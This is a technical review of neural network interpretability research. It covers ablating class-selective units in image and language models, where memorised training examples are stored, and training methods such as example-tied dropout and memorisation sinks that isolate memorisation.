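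The bed unit mentioned earlier is in an AlexNet trained on Places. Removing it had these effects:

| Measure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 365 classes | 50.6% to 50.4% |
| Youth hostels | −23 points |
| Bedrooms | −15 points |

Youth hostels and bedrooms are only two of 365 classes, so these large losses lowered the overall average by just 0.1 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

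Looking for the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. Places has 200 validation images per class. If removing a unit randomly changed the result for ten images in every class, the worst-hit of the 365 classes would typically lose about 5 points. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units, which they obtained by rotating the layer's activations. These removals damaged single classes less than removing actual units did, so chance cannot explain the specialisation.

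Selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy for any one class well, but predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would lose the most accuracy when that unit was removed. The classifier was right for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among the 365 classes. Selectivity is thus a useful but imperfect clue to a unit's function.

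For each class, the units whose removal most reduced accuracy were also removed one after another. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

In their networks, relying less on single units also did not always go with better generalisation. Batch normalisation reduced the damage that removing one unit did to any single class, but test accuracy stayed about the same. Dropout applied to whole feature maps reduced the damage much more, but the network trained with it was 2 percentage points less accurate.

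Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found 597 units, among the more selective half of one AlexNet layer, whose removal improved overall performance. Removing one of these units typically increased the loss slightly on the unit's preferred class and reduced it slightly on the others. This supports the view that a specialised unit can improve performance on its own class while worsening performance on others.

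Kanda and colleagues also cut layers down to 1,000 units with different mixtures of more and less selective ones. The best networks contained both kinds, which suggests that selective units are useful as part of a group even if many seem dispensable individually. The less selective units were still quite specialised, since the median selectivity in the layers was about 0.9. The study used only the five images per class that the networks recognised best, so the results may not hold for harder images.

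In the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) found that a unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly related to its importance for that class. The class a unit mattered most for was rarely the one it was most selective for.

### Differences between layers

The relation between a unit's selectivity and its importance can also change when researchers compare units within one layer instead of across the whole network. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) studied small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They ranked units by selectivity or mutual information, then removed them cumulatively from either end of the ranking.

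Across whole networks, neither a unit's selectivity nor its informativeness predicted its importance well. Within single layers of ReLU units, however, removing the more selective or informative units harmed performance more.

Amjad and colleagues attribute the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Here is a made-up example with two layers:

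| Layer | Unit's selectivity | Loss of accuracy when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 4 |
| Early | 0.2 | 5 |
| Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more. But all the selective units are in the late layer, where units matter less, so more selective units seem less important overall. Real networks have a similar structure. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth, while the damage from removing a unit decreases.

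Simpson's paradox cannot fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, because they also analysed each layer separately and still found no positive relation. Another difference is that Morcos and colleagues measured importance by removing single units, which underestimates the importance of units that can replace each other, while Amjad and colleagues removed many units together.

Selective units in early layers may be easy to replace. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, generated an image that strongly activated a chosen unit and counted how many other units in the layer responded even more strongly. In the early layers of a small convolutional network, selective units had more of these potential substitutes than unselective ones. The pattern faded in deeper layers, and Chen and colleagues did not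 find it in a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. This is only indirect evidence of redundancy, because a unit may respond strongly to one artificial image without being able to replace the chosen unit.

The effect of removing many units together also depends on their depth in the network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, either in random order or starting with the most class-selective. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the trained networks, while removing the most selective units first did more damage in the last part. This makes sense because the last layers prepare the final choice between classes.

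### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses units it has learned to use. It does not show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × *S*

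*S* is the average selectivity, taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training can reduce the loss by making the units less selective. The researchers left the output layer out of the average, since it has to be selective to classify inputs.

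They trained 20 networks at each setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of their two datasets, is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.57% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | no significant difference from no penalty |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | unchanged |
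| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

These networks could therefore do without most of their selectivity, and ResNet18 did better with less of it. Even the smallest reward for selectivity significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

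An additional penalty can sometimes improve a network just by making overfitting harder, so the gain in ResNet18 does not prove that selectivity itself was harmful. But rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, so the direction of the change matters. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the reward had made many units inactive or silent for most images, and found that this did not explain the loss of accuracy.

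A network could also remain selective despite the penalty by spreading selectivity over several units. For example, if one unit responds equally to frogs and ships and another responds only to ships, subtracting the second activation from the first gives a signal for frogs alone. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combination of activations with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than spread selectivity across units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, and combinations of units still distinguished the classes well even when single units did not.

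Ranadive and colleagues found that a much stronger penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 did little harm if they introduced it after the first epoch, but clearly reduced accuracy if they applied it from the start. Selective units in those layers may therefore help a network learn, even if it can later do without them.

The penalty changes the average selectivity of all the units, so these experiments do not show what any particular selective unit does. A network trained without selective units may solve the task differently, so the bed unit in Zhou and colleagues' network can be important to that network even if another recognises bedrooms without such a unit.

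### Selectivity combined with activity

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units chosen by their selectivity and activity. They measured a unit's selectivity for a class as the difference between its average activation on images of that class and on images of other classes. They measured its activity as its average activation over all images.

The researchers divided the units in each layer into four equal bands by selectivity, then divided each band into four groups by activity, giving 16 groups of equal size. They removed one group at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. A drop from second place to fiftieth, for example, scored 48.

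In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet, removing the group of units with the highest selectivity and activity did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, it did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups, whereas in the other two networks several other groups also mattered. The damage varied greatly by class and layer. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved bookcases down by nearly 300 places, but the damage to junco birds never exceeded 60 places in any layer.

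This helps to explain why the class selectivity index predicts a unit's importance so poorly. For a unit with an average activation of *a* on its preferred class and *b* on the others, the index is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*). The numerator is the kind of difference that Hayne and colleagues call selectivity. The denominator measures activity, so dividing by it removes information about how strongly the unit responds. The frog unit described earlier, with averages of 6 and 2, has the same index of 0.5 as a unit with averages of 0.06 and 0.02. If their outgoing weights are similar, removing the second unit will hardly change the network's output.

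Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the class from the activations of each group. The probes did well with units that responded much more to the class than to others, and also with units that responded much less to it. Removing the units that responded much less did not affect recognition of the class. Their activations on its images may already be close to zero, so setting them to zero changes little. A network therefore does not necessarily use the information that a probe can extract from its units.

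### How the measurement changes the answer

Most of these findings can be true of the same network. Suppose researchers remove different units from a network that distinguishes ten classes, including bedrooms. The figures in this example are made up.

| Removed | Training accuracy, all classes | Test accuracy, all classes | Test accuracy, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80% | 80% |
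| A unit that detects beds | 98% | 78% | 60% |
| One of two similar edge detectors | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Both edge detectors | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| A unit that fits mislabelled images | 97% | 81% | 80% |

The bed detector seems nearly irrelevant to overall accuracy, as selective units did to Morcos and colleagues, but it is very important for accuracy on bedrooms, as Zhou and colleagues found. The edge detectors seem useless if researchers remove them one at a time, although the network needs at least one of them.

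A unit that fits mislabelled images matters only on the training set. Morcos and colleagues used training accuracy to compare memorising with generalising networks but test loss to judge selective units, so their results do not show whether selective units help a network to memorise. To find out, researchers could remove selective units from networks trained on corrupted labels and measure accuracy separately on the correctly labelled and mislabelled training images.

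Random removal may also underestimate how much a network relies on particular units. A wide network with many frivolous units can lose a large share of its units at random without much damage, but fail if it loses a few well-chosen ones.

### Language models and other newer networks

Recent ablation studies mostly examine transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. They typically compare the effect of removing units that seem specialised with the effect of removing randomly chosen units from the same trained model. This tests the role of specialised units, but not whether removing units harms memorising networks more than generalising ones.

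Removing specialised groups of units usually does much more damage than removing random groups of the same size. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that, in seven language models, removing the 1% of units most responsive to the relevant grammatical pattern lowered scores on grammar tests by an average of 7.61%, while removing a random 1% lowered them by 1.68%. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a larger contrast in vision transformers, where removing groups of connected units that represent a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random units.

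Random units are a weak comparison, however, because many of them may do very little on any task. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies a small set of "keystone" neurons in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B and includes stricter controls. Removing these neurons made the model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights, or random neurons from a single type of component, did much less harm.

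Setting units to zero can also cause damage for reasons unrelated to their apparent role. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to a study that identified "language network" units in language models. Some of those units may have been outliers whose removal disrupts a model's abilities in general. Testing the model on tasks unrelated to language would help to show whether the damage is specific to language.

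How units are ranked for removal matters as much in language models as in image networks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares different ways of choosing 28 neurons to switch off, about 0.006% of a model's total. Switching off the neurons whose impact differed most between examples of a task and random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Switching off random neurons or those with the highest average impact made almost no difference. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), a study of models with 70 billion weights, rankings by activation missed a small group of neurons whose joint removal crippled the models.

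Removing specialised units can improve accuracy on other classes, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' image networks. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons specialised for classical music and jazz from an audio model that classifies music improved its accuracy on country and pop.

Removing a single neuron from a large language model often has an effect too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) measured how much removing neurons increased the loss on a model's written reasoning. The model had about 1.5 billion weights and 250,880 neurons in its fully connected layers. The median effect of removing a single neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce.

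To test whether the measurements were repeatable, Mishra ranked neurons, or groups of neurons, separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings:

| Neurons removed together | Spearman correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Only groups of about 100 neurons gave a reliable ranking. The effect of removing a group also differed from the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual measurements added up to a slight improvement, but removing the whole group made the model worse for 90% of the groups. Mishra attributes this to single effects cancelling each other out. Since each single measurement was smaller than the rounding error, some of the disagreement may instead come from adding up 100 unreliable numbers.

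Testing larger parts one at a time can mislead in the same way. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes an image network whose Mamba blocks adjust their processing to each input. Fixing those adjustments in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. Fixing them in all the blocks did a fifth to a third as much damage as disabling the blocks completely.

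Some single units have large, specific effects. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills in number puzzles one cell at a time. The researchers took 1,000 positions where two cells each had only one possible digit, and removed the neuron or neurons tied to the cell the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit for that cell fell by 0.59, while the model's score for the other cell hardly changed.

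## Are memorised training examples stored in particular units?

Removing a few units often makes a network lose a memorised example, but in an ordinary network those units are usually used for other examples too. Networks store memorised examples in separate units mainly when researchers design the training to do this. Ordinary training produces a partial separation, but between patterns of weights that each span many units.

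The idea of an overfitted unit implies that memorisation has a location. This could mean three things, which need different evidence:

- Necessity: the network needs certain units to reproduce a memorised example.
- Exclusivity: those units serve only that example.
- Harm: the network does better on new examples without those units.

Suppose a network has memorised a picture of a frog with the wrong label "truck", and it outputs "frog" once we remove units 3 and 8. The network needed those units to produce the wrong label. If removing them also makes it misclassify 200 pictures of real trucks, the units were not used only for the frog picture. Removing them could raise or lower accuracy on new pictures, so we would have to measure that accuracy to find out whether the units harmed generalisation.

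### Does memorisation happen in the last layers?

An early answer was that networks memorise in their last layers. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) trained image networks on either true or random labels, then fitted simple classifiers to each layer's activations. One of these, *k*-nearest neighbours, gives an image the most common label among the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The classifiers became steadily more accurate from layer to layer in networks trained on true labels, but could reproduce random labels only from the last layers.

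This shows where a simple classifier can read the memorised label, but the network may store the information it uses to produce that label elsewhere. For example, an early unit might respond to a scratch on the frog picture, and a late layer might turn that response into "truck". The early layer's activations for the picture would still be most similar to those for other frogs, so a classifier applied to that layer would not predict "truck". But removing the early unit would erase the memorised label.

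In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the layers more directly. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), after giving 10% of the training images a wrong label. During training, they compared the weight changes that reduced the loss on clean images with those that reduced it on mislabelled ones. The mislabelled 10% had about as much total influence on the weights as the clean 90%, mostly in the opposite direction. This was true throughout the network, so the last layers did not stand out.

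They also rewound single layers, replacing one layer's weights in the finished network with its weights from an earlier epoch. The networks had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30, so if the last layer stored them, rewinding it to a point before epoch 30 should have erased most of them. Rewinding the final layers did little damage. The layers that mattered more varied with the architecture, and were largely the same ones that mattered for clean images.

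Maini and colleagues also reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the rest of the network and retrained that layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not seen those images since the reset, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong labels.

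A failure in this test would be harder to interpret. Retraining might find weights that suit the clean images but no longer work with how the frozen layers process the mislabelled ones. In one layer of the MNIST network, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. A success is also limited evidence, because the test resets only one layer at a time. If two layers each held enough information, resetting either one would do no harm.

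The layer tests gave similar results without any wrong labels, when the researchers looked at unusual images that a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. Networks can memorise single images even when they train without labels, and *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* proposes two measures to locate this memorisation, one by layer and one by unit.

### How many units does one memorised image need?

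Maini and colleagues next looked for the units behind single images in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. They chose 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled training images, and for each one they repeated these steps:

1. Use gradients to find the unit whose removal should most increase the loss on the chosen image while keeping the loss on a random batch of other images low.
2. Set that unit's output to zero.
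3. Stop if the network's answer for the chosen image has changed. Otherwise, look for the next unit.

Tiny changes to an image can flip a network's answer, so the researchers averaged its answers over five slightly noisy copies of the image.

Changing the network's answer meant removing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten removals. The units were scattered similarly over many layers for both kinds of image. Removing the units for a mislabelled image left accuracy on the rest of the training set about 10% higher than removing those for a clean one.

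This is good evidence that particular units are necessary for a memorised image, but it is almost impossible for every such image to have units of its own. About 5,000 of the training images were mislabelled. If each needed five units to itself, the network would need about 25,000 units, but a typical ResNet-9 has only two or three thousand feature maps. Many units must therefore help with several memorised images. Accuracy on the whole training set could easily hide this overlap, because 90% of the images are correctly labelled.

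The lower count may also be partly due to small margins, which could make memorising networks fragile in general, rather than to where the network stores the information. Comparing mislabelled images with clean images that have equally small margins would help separate the two explanations.

Even so, the count is useful for finding wrong labels. If we picked one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image at random, the mislabelled one would have the lower count about 89% of the time. On the same measure, an existing method based on how early a network learns an image scored 87%, and another based on how soon the network forgets the image scored 93%.

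### Example-tied dropout

Since ordinary training does not give each memorised image its own units, Maini and colleagues changed the training by using example-tied dropout. A fixed share of each layer's units is always active. Each training image also activates a small selection of the remaining units, which stays the same for that image throughout training. The always-active units train on every image, so they should learn what the images have in common. The tied units can learn what is peculiar to the few images that activate them. After training, the researchers switch off all the tied units.

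The table shows accuracy before and after this step in a ResNet-9. For mislabelled images, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

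The fall on mislabelled images is about as large as it could be. With the tied units off, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 17.3% of the test images. A network that had never seen the wrong labels might misclassify a similar share of the mislabelled images. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give the assigned wrong label about 1.9% of the time. The CIFAR-10 network gave that label 3.1% of the time, so only a little of the memorisation remained in the always-active units.

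Removing the tied units also narrowed the gap between clean training accuracy and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Most of the narrowing came from a 9.1-point drop in accuracy on clean training images. Many of the clean images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, so the tied units had evidently stored these as well.

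Ordinary dropout did not have this effect. A network trained with it still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels, as did one with a comparable share of its connections removed. The split between the two groups of units involves a trade-off. In one series of runs, raising the share of always-active units from 10% to 60% increased post-removal accuracy on clean training images from 84.2% to 93.0%, but it also increased agreement with the wrong labels from 2.9% to 4.9%.

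The tied units count as harmful because test accuracy rose without them on all three datasets, though by only 0.1 points on SVHN. However, this result compares one specially trained network with and without those units, so it does not show that an ordinary network contains a similar group that someone could find and remove.

### Can one unit both memorise and generalise?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked for groups of units that store memorised examples in ordinary two-layer networks. The networks learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained them on half of all possible sums and gave many of these a wrong answer. Arithmetic is useful here because an exact rule separates what a network can generalise from what it has to memorise.

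They ranked the hidden units by strength, which is the largest contribution a unit's weights allow it to make to an output. To find the generalising group, they added units from the strongest down until accuracy on held-out sums was highest. To find the memorising group, they added units from the weakest up until the network reproduced the wrong answers.

In wide enough networks, the two groups did not overlap. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because the groups come from opposite ends of one ranking and can overlap only if together they have more units than the layer. Keeping only the generalising group improved accuracy on new sums, especially when few training answers were wrong, so some units in an ordinary network can be harmful. A method that kept every unit but changed the weights improved accuracy much more.

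In networks that learn modular addition, each unit has a weight for every possible value of the two inputs and the answer, and these weights tend to rise and fall in a regular wave as the value increases. Liu and Lu used this known pattern to split each unit's weights into the strongest wave and the remainder. Even in networks trained on data in which 80% of the answers were wrong, keeping only the strongest waves gave nearly perfect accuracy on new sums, while the remainder mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

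The networks had therefore learned the rule, but many units held both a piece of it and memorised answers. Applying the wave method only to the generalising group worked less well than applying it to the whole network, so the discarded units must have held useful parts of the rule. Unlike a procedure that gives each unit a single role, the wave method can describe this mixture. However, researchers must know the form of the rule in advance to use it, and they rarely do for photographs or text.

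### Memorised text in language models

Language models can memorise passages of text and repeat them almost word for word. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested five methods of finding the units responsible. They looked only at the fully connected layers, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge.

Researchers do not normally know which units store a passage, so one of the two benchmarks creates a known location. Chang and colleagues took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each definition, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the units and trained only the outgoing weights of those units until the model had memorised the text. They then measured recall:

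recall = (chosen units that the method finds) / (all chosen units)

When the definition was stored in 0.1% of the units and a method could select 0.5%, random guessing would find about 0.5% of the units that stored it. The best method, Hard Concrete, found more than 80% of them in three of four models. It learns which units to switch off together instead of judging each one separately.

The other benchmark uses passages that models memorised during their original training. The researchers removed the units that a method identified for one passage and measured how many of its tokens (words or parts of words) the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this for other memorised passages. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the units in nearly every layer.

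| Method | GPT2-XL, target passage | GPT2-XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target passage | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random units | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The named units matter far more than random ones, which is evidence that they are necessary. But there are many of them: 0.5% of the units in GPT2-XL is about 1,500, compared with about five for a mislabelled picture in the ResNet-9. Removing units across many layers also erased a passage much better than removing the same number from one layer, except when that layer was the first one tested, where the removals severely damaged other passages too.

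The damage to other passages is evidence that the units are not exclusive to one passage. Removing the units for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The benchmark cannot show whether the methods are too imprecise to separate related passages or the models use the same units for them.

Removing the units slightly raised the models' perplexity on ordinary text with every method, meaning that they predicted it slightly less well. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) later reported that, in small models, removing units or weights with methods such as Hard Concrete and Slimming suppressed memorisation but substantially lowered accuracy, especially in mathematics.

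Memorised examples may also be stored outside the fully connected layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a disagreement about where language models memorise. Some studies point to the early layers, but another reduced memorisation by switching off attention, the mechanism that passes information between words, in the last layers. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, which generate images, a small set of attention components contained 61.4% of the units that an earlier method had linked to memorised images. The figure was 77.1% in the first four layers.

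### Why ordinary text is hard to remove

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared two kinds of memorised text. They trained small language models on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 passages that they repeated 128 times each. In one version the repeated passages were ordinary stories, and in the other they contained strings of random tokens. The researchers then tried to find and remove the units responsible for the repeated passages.

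The random strings were easier to remove without harming the model. This matters for research on label corruption, because wrong labels are more like random strings than like ordinary text. A model can use its knowledge of grammar and plot to memorise a story, so removing the story may damage that knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach the solution that keeps memorisation entirely separate from general features.

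The researchers tried to force the separation by training one group of units only on repeated text and the other group only on all other text. The model learned more slowly, because its general units could learn nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorising units also made its predictions of new text worse, even though those units had trained only on repeated text.

Removing the memorising units harms the model's output on ordinary text because the memorising and general units adapt to each other. Suppose the right output is 10 and the memorising units add 3 whenever the model processes ordinary text. The general units then learn to supply the other 7. If we remove the memorising units, the output falls to 7, even though ordinary text never changed the memorising units' weights. Storing memorised text in known units is therefore not enough to make those units safe to remove.

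### Memorisation sinks

Memorisation sinks avoid both problems by adapting example-tied dropout to language models. In the small models, 70% of the units in each fully connected layer, the general units, were active for all text. The remaining units were the sinks, and each passage activated 30% of them, the same ones at every repetition. The general units could therefore learn from all the text but could not come to rely on any particular sink.

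The method works because networks partly forget a memorised passage while they train on other text. General units change with every passage, so they keep losing the details specific to any one passage. Sinks change less often, so they retain more of those details. Once the sinks predict a passage well, its loss is low and the general units have little left to learn from it.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on a mixture of web text and repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half, but not all, of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as models with ordinary training, and at least as well as models that saw each story only once. The method depends on recognising repeated passages. It still worked when identification was wrong in 10% of cases, but much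 less well at 50%.

In a follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own selection of sinks. Each fully connected layer of their billion-weight model had 500 general units and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of those sinks.

To test removing an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two standard methods that change the weights after training damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

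Even in this model, no unit is reserved for one article. With six million articles and 100 of 8,000 sinks active for each, an average sink is active for about 75,000 articles. Two articles share only about one sink per layer on average, so each article's combination of sinks is nearly exclusive to it. The experiment therefore shows that training can store memorised facts in units that can be removed, without giving any fact a unit of its own.

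### Separating directions instead of units

Memorisation may be easier to separate from generalisation if we divide a network into parts other than units. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides a layer's weights into directions, each a pattern of changes to many weights at once. Removing a direction leaves every unit in place but slightly changes what many of them compute.

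One way to look for memorised examples is to rank directions in weight space by curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. With 100 training examples, a direction that the network uses for all of them might have a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. A direction that stores one memorised example might have a curvature of 20 for that example and 0 for the other 99, so its average is only 0.2. Memorised examples are therefore likely to be stored in directions with low average curvature.

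Computing the curvature of every direction in a large network would take too much computation. For a weight matrix *W*, Merullo and colleagues use the approximation

*F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*

where *A* summarises how the inputs to the layer vary together, *G* does the same for the gradients at its output, and ⊗ combines every pattern in one with every pattern in the other. The estimated curvature of each combination is the product of two numbers, one from *G* and one from *A*. The researchers keep the combinations with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 75%, and remove the rest.

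They tried this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels, editing only its first and last fully connected blocks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images given the memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled training images given the true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

These directions were harmful, since the network did better on new images without them. A similar network trained on clean labels scored 77.2%, so the edit recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to the random labels. Unlike example-tied dropout, the edit worked on a network trained in the ordinary way.

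The curvature edit cut exact reproduction of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4% in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. A comparison method used examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. Famous historical quotations were not among those examples, and the model still reproduced 60.0% of them after that method, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit.

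The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Besides memorised passages, low-curvature directions also seem to hold specialised mechanisms for arithmetic and rarely used facts, so removing them harms some useful abilities.

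Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and computed the curvature exactly in each layer of a small ResNet. In the first layer, keeping only about 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions. This is the opposite of what one would expect if only the last layers memorised.

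The separation also depends on which images the researchers use to measure curvature. In networks trained with 10% wrong labels, the separation was clearer when they used only correctly labelled images, especially in a late layer, but outside an experiment people usually don't know which labels are wrong. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the method reduces memorisation in general and cannot delete a chosen example.

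## How do units come to play different roles during training?

Units start with different random weights, and training turns small differences between them into different roles. Theory and experiments on small networks explain this process fairly well, but they explain much less about why some units help only on the training set.

### The competition conjecture

Zhao and Zhang suggested in 2021 that overfitted units "compete with core units for training opportunities". They thought this competition had kept the core units of one network in their four-network experiment from developing fully, which would explain its lower peak accuracy. They offered this as an intuitive explanation that deserved further study, but did not test it. That network and the pretrained one were trained separately, so a difference in training settings could also explain the lower peak.

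Their measurements during training do show units becoming more specialised. Feature entropy in the last convolutional layer fell sharply in the first epoch and then slowly, much as the training loss did. The selective rate also fell, so units responded to fewer and fewer pictures of the snake. Many confusing units may therefore have responded to the snake early on and stopped later.

These figures, however, are for the whole layer. Zhao and Zhang did not follow single units, on the grounds that the randomness of gradient descent shuffles units between epochs. But gradient descent changes each unit's weights in small steps and never swaps units, so researchers can follow a unit throughout training, as several later studies did.

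### Each unit learns only from the examples that activate it

Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, worked out which training examples change a given unit's weights. A ReLU is flat for negative sums, so an example that leaves a unit inactive has no effect on that unit's incoming weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, trained on squared error, the change in a weight is

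Δ*w* = η Σ *x* · *v* · (*y* − *ŷ*)

The sum includes only the examples that activate the unit. Here *x* is the input that the weight multiplies, *v* is the unit's outgoing weight, *y* is the right answer, *ŷ* is the network's output and η is the learning rate.

Take two hidden units with incoming weights (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), no biases, outgoing weights of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The network trains on three examples:

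| Example | Input | Activations of units 1 and 2 | Output | Right answer | Change to unit 1 | Change to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 3 | (0.2, 0) | none |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | none | (0, −0.2) |
| C | (2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |

Unit 1 learns from A and C, and unit 2 from B and C, so the two units learn from different parts of the network's training set.

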